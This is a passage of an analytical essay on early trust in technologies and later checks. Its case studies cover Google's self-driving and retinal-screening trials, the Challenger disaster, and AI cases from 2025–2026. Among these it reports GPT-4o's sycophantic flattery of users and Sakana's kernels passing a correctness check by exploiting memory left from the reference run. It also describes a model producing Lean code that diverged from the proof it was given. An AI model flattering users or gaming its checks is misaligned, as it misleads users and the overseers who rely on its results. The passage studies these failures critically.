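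Private testing also gives a company data on what the voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Training a model on a large share of Arena data raised its win rate on a related set of questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper recommended that LMArena limit the number of private variants and publish every score. LMArena refused to publish scores for models that were not publicly available, arguing that those scores would mean nothing to the public. That is reasonable if the leaderboard is a buyer's guide, but readers need at least the number of variants to judge how much selection contributed to a winning score.

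### In defence of demonstrations

One genuine success can prove that something is possible, as the robot hand's solve did when it was filmed without cuts, and sometimes that is the only question in dispute. Investors and other researchers then have a reason to look harder at a problem they had dismissed.

Demonstrations also attract scrutiny that a report released with little publicity might never get. A columnist questioned Google's video within a day, and anyone could compare it with the prompts Google had published. According to Marshall, some members of the British public had said they would not take the experts' word and wanted to see a crash for themselves. The Board staged a full-size one, which also gave the engineers measurements to compare with their predictions.

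A public trial can also expose a fault. The aircraft fire stopped a regulation based mostly on small ground tests. Critics may have been right that the test crash was unfair, but real crashes are messy too. A trial can expose faults in this way only if the audience would see it fail and the organisers can't film it again.

People know that promotional films flatter the product, but they can't discount for the flattery without knowing whether it comes from the lighting or from a person typing the questions. The usual answer from companies, that everyone knows such films are promotional, is therefore less convincing.

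### What a viewer needs to know

A few facts would let a viewer work out what a demonstration can support:

- **Attempts.** How many times did the team try, including rehearsals, and how many attempts failed? By the Bayes calculation, one success picked from ten tries is almost no evidence of reliability.
- **Selection within the attempt.** If the system produced several answers at each step, who picked the one on show?
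- **Edits.** What did the makers cut, speed up or reorder? A shortened pause matters little in a translation tool and a great deal in a car.
- **Human help.** Did anyone steer the machine, rewrite a request, give a hint or stand ready to take over?
- **The task.** Who chose it, and had the developers practised on it? A stranger's request, made on the spot, is worth more than a prepared one.
- **The conditions.** What did the system have that it will not have in use, such as a special map, extra sensors or a tidy room?
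- **The version.** Can the audience get the same system now? If not, which parts exist and which are planned?
- **The difficulty.** How hard was this compared with ordinary use, and with the tests the system has already had?

Disclosures about how a demonstration was made help only if they appear with it. Standage disclosed his method, Google published its prompts and the Board printed its force calculations, but most of the audience saw none of this. OpenAI did better by putting the robot hand's success rates directly below the video, though people who saw only a shared clip would still have missed them. A caption in the picture itself, such as "best of five answers" or "mapped route, third take", would remain in every copy. Adding one would take the makers little effort, though it would make the demonstration somewhat less impressive.

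## Six cases of early trust and later checks

Developers not only show early successes to audiences but also act on them, by handing the system to users or announcing a discovery. In the cases below, a later check exposed something the developers had not tested, sometimes within a day and sometimes after months of use.

### Commuters in Google's self-driving cars

In August 2012 Google said that its self-driving cars had covered more than 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. The project's engineers then wanted to know what ordinary drivers would think of the technology, so they lent cars to Google employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. Google dates this trial to autumn 2012, but Reuters dates it to 2013. The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on.

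By the zero-failure formula, 300,000 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above one per 100,000 miles, about five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Trained drivers, usually in pairs, had also sat in the cars, ready to take over. The mileage was therefore evidence about the car when supervised by an alert professional, and nobody had tested it with a tired commuter.

Google told the volunteers to watch the road at all times. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew cameras were filming them. In its monthly report for October 2015, Google described a man who turned round to search the back seat for his laptop, to charge his phone, while the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour. In 2017 John Krafcik, who by then ran the project, showed reporters footage of volunteers putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. He said that drivers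 who had lost track of the traffic found it hard to take over again. At 65 miles an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to work out what is happening travels about 145 metres in that time.

The volunteers had some reason to trust the car, because it usually drove itself well. Suppose a driver needs to step in once every 1,000 miles and commutes 40 freeway miles a day. She will go five weeks, on average, between interventions, and every uneventful day gives her a reason to pay less attention. Improving the car makes this worse, because the gaps get longer. Google's report concluded that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works".

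The engineers considered ways to keep drivers alert, but Krafcik said the company gave up on shared driving within days of the sleeping incident. The prototype it unveiled in 2014 had no steering wheel or pedals. The project became Waymo in 2016 and now carries passengers without a driver. Tesla continued to sell a system that depended on the driver's attention. American investigators concluded that Walter Huang, who died in his Tesla in 2018, had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and had relied too much on the car.

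Google discovered the problem because it had put cameras in the cars. The volunteers said their commute had become less tiring, so a satisfaction survey would have made the trial look like a success.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and people may go blind if the damage isn't caught in time. When Google's health researchers began working in Thailand on an AI system that reads photographs of the retina, the country had about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses in clinics already took these photographs, but patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read them. The system was meant to give a result in less than ten minutes.

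The system's laboratory results were excellent. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2019) tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. It caught 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, while human graders caught 74%. It raised false alarms on 4% of the rest, compared with 2% for the graders. The photographs came from real Thai patients, so the test was closer to the intended use than most laboratory tests are. But the researchers counted only photographs clear enough to grade.

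Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, then studied the system at 11 clinics by observing and interviewing nurses. Most of the team worked for Google, so the developer was examining its own product. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to grade. Poor lighting spoiled many of the pictures because few clinics had a room that the nurses could darken properly. The developers had deliberately set a high standard for image quality to prevent guesses in doubtful cases.

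Because the system rejects some photographs, it will find a smaller share of cases in a clinic than the laboratory figure implies. If the rejected photographs show disease as often as the others, a system that catches 97% of the cases in the photographs it accepts will identify only about 76% of all cases by itself, and people will have to deal with the rest.

Under the rules of the study, a patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic, which could mean a long journey and a lost day's work. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see nothing wrong in the picture, and some of them discouraged patients from taking part. The system also depended on the internet. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours during a screening session, it saw 100 patients instead of the expected 200.

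Google's researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs, along with the patient's records, before anyone had to travel. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, followed more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who read the same photographs caught 85%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Despite the troubles of 2020, the system could work outside the laboratory. Its developers had been right about how well it could read clear photographs, but they had not tested how often busy clinics could take them.

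### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

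OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Evaluations on fixed sets of questions, including those about behaviour, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also asks expert testers to talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

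A few experts felt uneasy about an update with good scores, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

Nobody had measured sycophancy itself. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before launch. The A/B test could not make up for this, because people tend to like flattery. A sycophantic model would pass it at least as easily as an honest one, so it was not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

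Users' approval probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that are rated highly. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to the signals used to rate answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company had therefore trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to decide whether it was ready, which gave the model the same advantage as a program tested on the examples it learned from.

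By Sunday 27 April, after two days of complaints and internal monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle, and said it would now announce even small changes and list their known limitations.

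OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and the value of their warnings depends on that rate. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they will feel uneasy about nine bad ones and 27 good ones. A company that blocks all of these will stop three good updates for each bad one. It can do better by testing them for a few more days, which in April 2025 might have been enough for someone to ask what exactly felt wrong.

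### The AI CUDA Engineer

AI models run on graphics processors, where small programs called kernels do the arithmetic. Faster kernels save a lot of money. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models write kernels in CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's chips. The system imitates evolution by keeping the fastest kernels and basing the next generation on them. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard library for AI programming, and published thousands of them.

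Within about a day, programmers who had downloaded the kernels were posting very different results. One reran a kernel with a reported 150-fold speed-up and found it about three times slower than the ordinary version. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, said that Sakana had timed its kernels in two ways and got wildly different results, and that this should have made the team stop and think.

The fault lay in the scoring program, which was supposed to reject any kernel whose output differed from a reference answer. Sakana acknowledged that its system had avoided this check in some cases by exploiting how the program handled memory. Outside programmers explained that the correct answer could still be in memory from the reference run, so a kernel that returned this memory without calculating anything looked correct and extremely fast.

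A search for the fastest kernel is very good at finding such faults, even when they are rare. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistimed by the scorer, so that it appears 100 times faster than it is. A search through 5,000 independent candidates has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one of these, and it will beat every correctly timed kernel. This is a harsher version of the optimizer's curse, because measuring the winner again with the same scorer will repeat the error. Developers can find the fault only by checking the result in a different way.

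Sakana apologised, thanked the readers who had found the problem and tightened its scoring. In September 2025 its researchers published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduced a stricter benchmark. Some of the original speed-ups may well have been genuine, but no one could tell which from the original scores. Outsiders could check the claim so quickly only because Sakana had released the kernels with it.

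Developers' assumptions about their tests can fail in other ways too. In 2026, several laboratories discovered flaws in the isolation of test environments that they had believed were isolated.

### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, ranging from minor puzzles to famous conjectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

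Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He listed a problem as open on his site if he personally did not know of a paper that solved it. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

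The people closest to the work had described it more carefully. A few days earlier, Bubeck had praised GPT-5 for discovering that a problem on Bloom's list had been solved 20 years before. Mark Sellke, who ran much of the larger search, wrote that he and a colleague had found solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open". Weil changed "listed as open" to "unsolved", which made a good result in searching old papers sound like a breakthrough in mathematics. Someone could easily have checked the claim by looking at the dates on the ten papers or asking Bloom what his label meant.

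The search was still useful, because Bloom could correct his list and mathematicians can waste months on a problem that someone solved decades ago in an obscure journal. The mistake also did not show that AI was incapable of solving open problems. The October 2025 claim was false, but a similar claim would have been much easier to believe by May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the conjecture as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model.

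### The Navier–Stokes proof

By September 2026 OpenAI had a far larger mathematical claim, and this time it checked the result by machine before announcing it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density (taken as 1) with velocity **u**, pressure *p* and viscosity *ν*, they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0

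The term **f** is an outside force, such as stirring. Engineers use the equations every day, but mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. It could instead blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations sometimes fail to describe them.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for an answer. Under its official problem statement, any of four results, labelled A to D, counts as an answer. In A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while in C and D, some smooth flow under some smooth force breaks down.

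OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. The company had heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of Clay's problems, and it had just seen a jump in the performance of a new internal model. It set groups of AI agents to work on all the remaining problems. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, reached a proof on 5 September after about 88 hours. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid at rest into a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite.

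GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and checking it. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The check ended on 6 September, two days before the announcement.

This test was far more severe than any in the other cases. A false theorem would almost certainly have failed it, unless Lean has a serious bug. OpenAI also published the code, so outsiders could check it themselves. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, confirmed that it compiled, and said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the community seemed to accept the proof as correct on that basis. Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

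Mathematical institutions worded their statements more cautiously. The European Mathematical Society celebrated the achievement in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) but said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

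#### Which problem the proof solves

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, from September 2026, says the problem is solved as Clay wrote it, but not as many experts imagine it. Most of them usually leave out the force **f** because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blow-up can happen. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the force might make the equations break down, and OpenAI's proof uses a closely related strategy. Some mathematicians may therefore feel that the proof uses a loophole. The blow-up depends so heavily on the force that it was unclear whether anyone could adapt the method to work without it.

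Both views are consistent with the four statements. Statement C requires only one force that causes a breakdown. Statement A, which concerns fluids with no force on them, could still be true. OpenAI said plainly in its announcement that its fluid has a force on it, and Clay's rules accept such an answer. But a reader who saw only the headline might reasonably think that mathematicians now knew what happens in a fluid with no force on it.

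On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with no outside force. Understanding AI describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's. The pair did not publish a file of numerical data on which a key step depends, though the paper promises it, so nobody outside the team could fully check the claim when it appeared. (Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been using the forcing method before OpenAI's announcement, and they suspect that OpenAI learned of their approach. The company denies using their work.)

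#### Two proofs that differ

In October, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean code with OpenAI's 166-page paper and found that they do not contain the same proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest results in the Lean code need *m* + 5, which makes them weaker because they assume more. In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

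The mismatch can arise because the AI system starts with a correct Lean version of the theorem and a written proof, then keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but it does not check the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues show the effect with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Astra returned valid Lean code with the correct factors, so the code passed the check even though the proof it was supposed to translate was wrong.

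The researchers say that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they say it needs the same review as any other paper. Their examples support that conclusion. The Lean proof uses the weaker bound, so the theorem does not need the stronger one. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger bound in new work will be relying on a step that Lean did not check.

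Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because a translator must resolve every ambiguity in the text. Some translations can still be checked. The researchers checked two passages of this one themselves, with some help from Astra, but found the work slow and delicate.

The replies narrowed the disagreement. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatch without an error in either proof, but the machine check would then cover only one of them.

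James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the written version of the result, and Buckmaster called it terribly written. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, signed a statement on 11 September about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded ten days later by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and explain new results, but gave it no say in the pace of the company's research.

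#### The position in December 2026

The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported on 19 October that mathematicians still disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem, although Gómez-Serrano had spoken of a consensus a month earlier. Both accounts can be right if mathematicians accept the theorem in the Lean code but disagree about the paper, or about which version of the problem matters.

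The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced in November received a fuller check. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, and a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. Two organisations that support Lean examined and certified both the statement and the proof. Humans have not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence, according to a BBC report relayed in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

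In December 2026, a prize decision was still years away. Clay considers a solution only after it has been in a qualifying publication for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Even if the proof had appeared in one on the day it was announced, the two years would run until September 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

OpenAI's next large claim came with less evidence. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics and is part of another Clay problem. But the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. Outsiders therefore had nothing to check at first, whereas in September they could run the code on the day of the announcement.

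### What case reports cannot show

These cases show that developers sometimes trust an early success too much and how that can happen, but they don't show how often such trust is justified. When a developer releases a system on thin evidence and nothing goes wrong, people have little reason to write about it. Suppose 1,000 teams do this and 50 of their systems fail. If journalists and researchers describe 40 of the failures and five of the successes, 89% of the published cases will be failures, although the true rate is 5%. Collecting more cases in the same way would not correct the figure.

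A proper estimate would need a list of releases and announcements compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, with the evidence the developers had at the time. Companies hold most of that information. In its account of GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI mentions five major updates in the model's first year, but not what the testers had thought of each one. Most of the details here come from accounts the developers wrote after the outcome was public, when they had reasons to seem candid. Those accounts are more reliable evidence of what the developers failed to test than of how confident they were beforehand.

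| Case | What impressed the developers | What they had not tested | Who found the gap | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's commuter trial, 2013 | More than 300,000 miles without an accident under computer control | Whether ordinary drivers would keep watching the road | Google, from cameras in the cars | Google gave up on shared driving |
| Retinal screening in Thailand, 2018–2020 | 97% of cases caught in clear photographs | Photographs from dim rooms, slow internet and the cost of referrals | Google's own researchers, at the clinics | Specialists reviewed rejected photographs before patients had to travel |
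| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good evaluations and users who liked it | Sycophancy | Expert testers sensed a problem; users and OpenAI's monitoring confirmed it after release | OpenAI restored the old version and promised new tests and grounds for blocking a launch |
| AI CUDA Engineer, February 2025 | Reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times | Whether kernels could fool the scoring program | Outside programmers, within about a day | Sakana apologised and built a stricter benchmark |
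| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Solutions to ten problems "listed as open" | Whether the solutions were new | Thomas Bloom, who runs the list | OpenAI's staff withdrew the claim |
| Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | A proof that passed a check in Lean | Whether the written proof matched the code | Bastounis and colleagues, a month later | Confidence in the theorem held, but the written proof still needs review |

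## Who is most confident: builders, managers or outsiders

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but the company released it anyway. People in the same organisation often disagree about how far to trust a system. One view is that builders trust it least because they have watched it fail, and another is that they trust it most because they have spent years on it. Studies of the space shuttle and of nuclear missiles support the first view, while a study of climate modellers supports the second.

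### The odds of losing a shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

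This was Feynman's personal view, printed as an appendix, and not a finding of the commission. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, the chairman tried to persuade him to tone it down, and Feynman threatened to resign if the commission left it out.

The shuttle flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011, and the crew died on two of them, a rate of 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such losses would have been about one in a million.

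NASA officials had better evidence of the shuttle's risk at the time. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Richard Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that slightly better than 1 in 100 was possible with special care. The officials objected that those rockets carried no people and that, for a crewed vehicle, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

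His figures for the liquid-fuelled main engines show a less clear division between engineers and managers. The last column gives the probability of at least one failure in 135 missions under each estimate.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail | Chance of at least one such failure in 135 missions |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% |
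| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of them | 1 in 300 | 36% |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 74% to 93% |

The people who built the space shuttle's main engines thought failure was 33 times less likely than the NASA engineers who supervised them did. NASA never lost a shuttle to a main engine failure, which slightly favours the builders' estimate. But an engine with a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each mission would get through 135 missions about a quarter of the time, and NASA redesigned the engines several times after 1986.

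Feynman collected some of these estimates in informal interviews, and he does not say how many people he asked. He also spoke to the engineers after the accident, which may have made them more pessimistic. The managers' 1 in 100,000 was an official position, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between what people say officially and what they say in private.

### How past flights became proof of safety

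Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. By the zero-failure formula, 24 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 12%. A count of losses also leaves out the warnings from several earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the O-rings or leaked past them. Because the shuttle had survived, reviewers accepted the same damage as a tolerable risk for the next flight. Feynman compared this to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

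In one case the gas had burned through a third of an O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the O-rings were not designed to erode, and Feynman compared them to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor.

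Officials also relied on a formula to predict the depth of erosion. Its makers had fitted it to scattered data, and Feynman judged from the scatter alone that erosion could easily be twice as deep as predicted.

The standards for the main engines slipped in a similar way. NASA's original rule certified an engine for a given time only if two samples had run for twice that time without failing. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after 1,375 seconds (adjusted to full power), and NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. When people complained that the factor of two had gone, defenders of the limit cited a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, since half of that, 1,900 seconds, was above the limit. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Defenders also argued that a crack was not a failure unless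 the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that inspections might catch cracks in time, but the evidence that cracks always grew slowly enough was thin.

Setting limits for turbine blades is technical work, so some engineers presumably took part in this reasoning, which makes it hard to blame the overconfidence on managers alone. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure without choosing between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. In *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, a 1986 report in The Christian Science Monitor, he likewise said that NASA had either misled the public intentionally or lacked common sense.

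### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, drawing on 140 interviews with guidance specialists, military officers and defence officials. Nobody could test that accuracy fully, because nobody could fire a missile at its real target.

He described the pattern as a curve showing how people's uncertainty changes with their distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among those who produce the knowledge, such as the specialists who measure and calculate a missile's errors. It is low among those who rely on the results and are committed to the programme, and high again among outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the "certainty trough". (The name is confusing, because people in the trough are the most certain.)

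A specialist who estimates a missile's accuracy knows which errors she measured and which she had to guess. The officer who plans to use the missile may receive only the final number. Among outsiders, Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue. He had long been sceptical of missiles, and people who shared his doubts tended to want more money for bombers.

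The shuttle program fits this pattern fairly well, because its managers were confident while its engineers and an outside consultant were wary. Rocketdyne's engineers were an exception, since they were close to the work but almost as confident as the managers.

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) also presents the curve as only a sketch. It claims only that confidence does not simply rise or fall with closeness to a technology. The curve's horizontal axis combines knowledge with loyalty. Goldwater was further from the guidance laboratories than an Air Force commander was, but he was also on the other side of a political dispute, and either could explain his doubts. An outsider with no stake in the dispute has no obvious place on the curve.

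### Climate modellers and their models

General circulation models are climate models that divide the atmosphere and oceans into cells and calculate how air, water and heat move between them. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed people who build these models and the atmospheric scientists they deal with. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), she found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings.

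Some of Lahsen's evidence came from meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. Most had trained in analysing real weather and wanted to check the models against it. They complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality" and did not let outside ideas in, according to a passage quoted in *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a blog critical of climate research. One group of modellers joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data disagreed with their model. Lahsen thought such jokes might show that modellers recognised the tendency in themselves.

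A single verb can confuse a model's results with evidence about the real world. *Trusting the Models* (Fleck, 2006) describes a paper that used a climate model to study drought and the collapse of the Classic Maya. The paper carefully discussed the model's faults, but then said that its simulated figures "confirm" a pattern of rainfall shortages in Yucatan. Fleck pointed out that the figures showed only that the model produced such shortages.

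Lahsen amended the certainty trough in two ways. She rejected the assumption that producers are always the best judges of their product's accuracy. She also found it hard to say who the producers were, because work on a climate model happens at several sites and the same scientist may both build and use models.

Lahsen's claim about modellers' attitudes does not settle whether climate projections are accurate, because a modeller can trust even a good model too much. Quanta Magazine's *A 3D Model of Earth* (2025) reports that observed climate changes are bearing out the modellers' predictions while also exposing shortcomings in the models. Lahsen objected when a blogger summarised her as saying that modellers had "an unhealthy belief in their models". Replying to Fleck, she wrote that people in every field confuse their models with reality, and that modellers as a group know the danger well.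 One modeller in her study had said that it was easy to get a bad name by publishing whatever a model produced and "really believing it".

Some modellers dispute that they overtrust their models. *Truth Machines* mocked climate scientists for suspecting the data when models and measurements of the tropical atmosphere disagreed. Isaac Held, a prominent climate modeller, replied that they had a reason, because the models, the measurements and basic theory all agree when the Pacific warms during an El Niño. He added that most of his colleagues spend most of their time comparing models with observations and studying the differences. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them." Held and Hayhoe were describing their own profession, though, and someone in a profession closed to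 outside criticism might well describe it the same way.

### How both can be true

MacKenzie wrote about how certain people are, and Lahsen partly about how well they find faults. A modeller may be less certain of her results than a politician who quotes them, and still miss an error that a meteorologist would spot. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating all builders as alike.

Few people build a whole system. A scientist who writes the part of a climate model that handles clouds knows its weaknesses, but she relies on other people's code for the oceans, which puts her in the certainty trough for that part. Suppose a system has ten parts, built by ten engineers, and works only if every part does. Each engineer gives her own part a 95% chance of working and the other nine, whose faults she has not seen, 99% each. She will then estimate an 87% chance that the whole system works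 (0.95 × 0.99⁹). If each engineer is right about her own part, and the parts fail independently, the true figure is 60% (0.95¹⁰). All ten engineers therefore overrate the system, even though each doubts her own part more than her colleagues do.

People's confidence also depends on the evidence that reaches them. A manager who hears "a safety factor of three" does not see the damaged O-rings, and a modeller who works with simulations all day may see less real weather than a meteorologist does. An organisation can change what people see by having a separate group look for faults, as NASA did with the shuttle's software. The testers were adversarial towards the programmers and treated any error they found as serious. Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards there, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. Climate research has a looser version of this check, since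 modellers have an incentive to look for faults in rival models.

Finally, some people have to defend the system in public. NASA's managers needed money from Congress, and climate modellers faced politically motivated attacks on their work. The experiments on self-persuasion suggest that arguing a case makes people believe it more, and that this applies to opponents such as Goldwater too. A builder who becomes the system's spokesman may therefore become less cautious, even though she still knows as much about its faults.

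### What would settle it for AI laboratories

A useful study would put the same questions to the people who trained a model, the company's own testers, its executives and outside evaluators. Before release, they would privately give probabilities for outcomes that could be checked later, such as the share of a held-out test the model will pass or whether the company will withdraw it within a month. The researchers would record which part of the system each person had built, which results they had seen and whether they would be presenting the system. Paying for accuracy would discourage people from repeating the official line.

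The questions would need to be about fairly common events. Suppose engineers put the chance of a withdrawal at 10% per release and executives put it at 2%. If the engineers are right, there is still a 12% chance of no withdrawals in 20 releases, so even several years of releases might not show who was better calibrated. Comparing predicted and actual scores on hundreds of separate tasks would show it much sooner.

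Two sources from 2025 offer partial evidence on who is most confident. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, testers who had talked to the model were warier than the people who decided to release it, but the account covers only one release and gives no probabilities. METR's trial of AI coding tools collected numerical forecasts in advance. Economists and machine-learning specialists, who were further from the work, made larger errors than the programmers who would use the tools. But those programmers had not built the tools, and METR did not survey the builders separately.

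## The record of forecasts made from early successes

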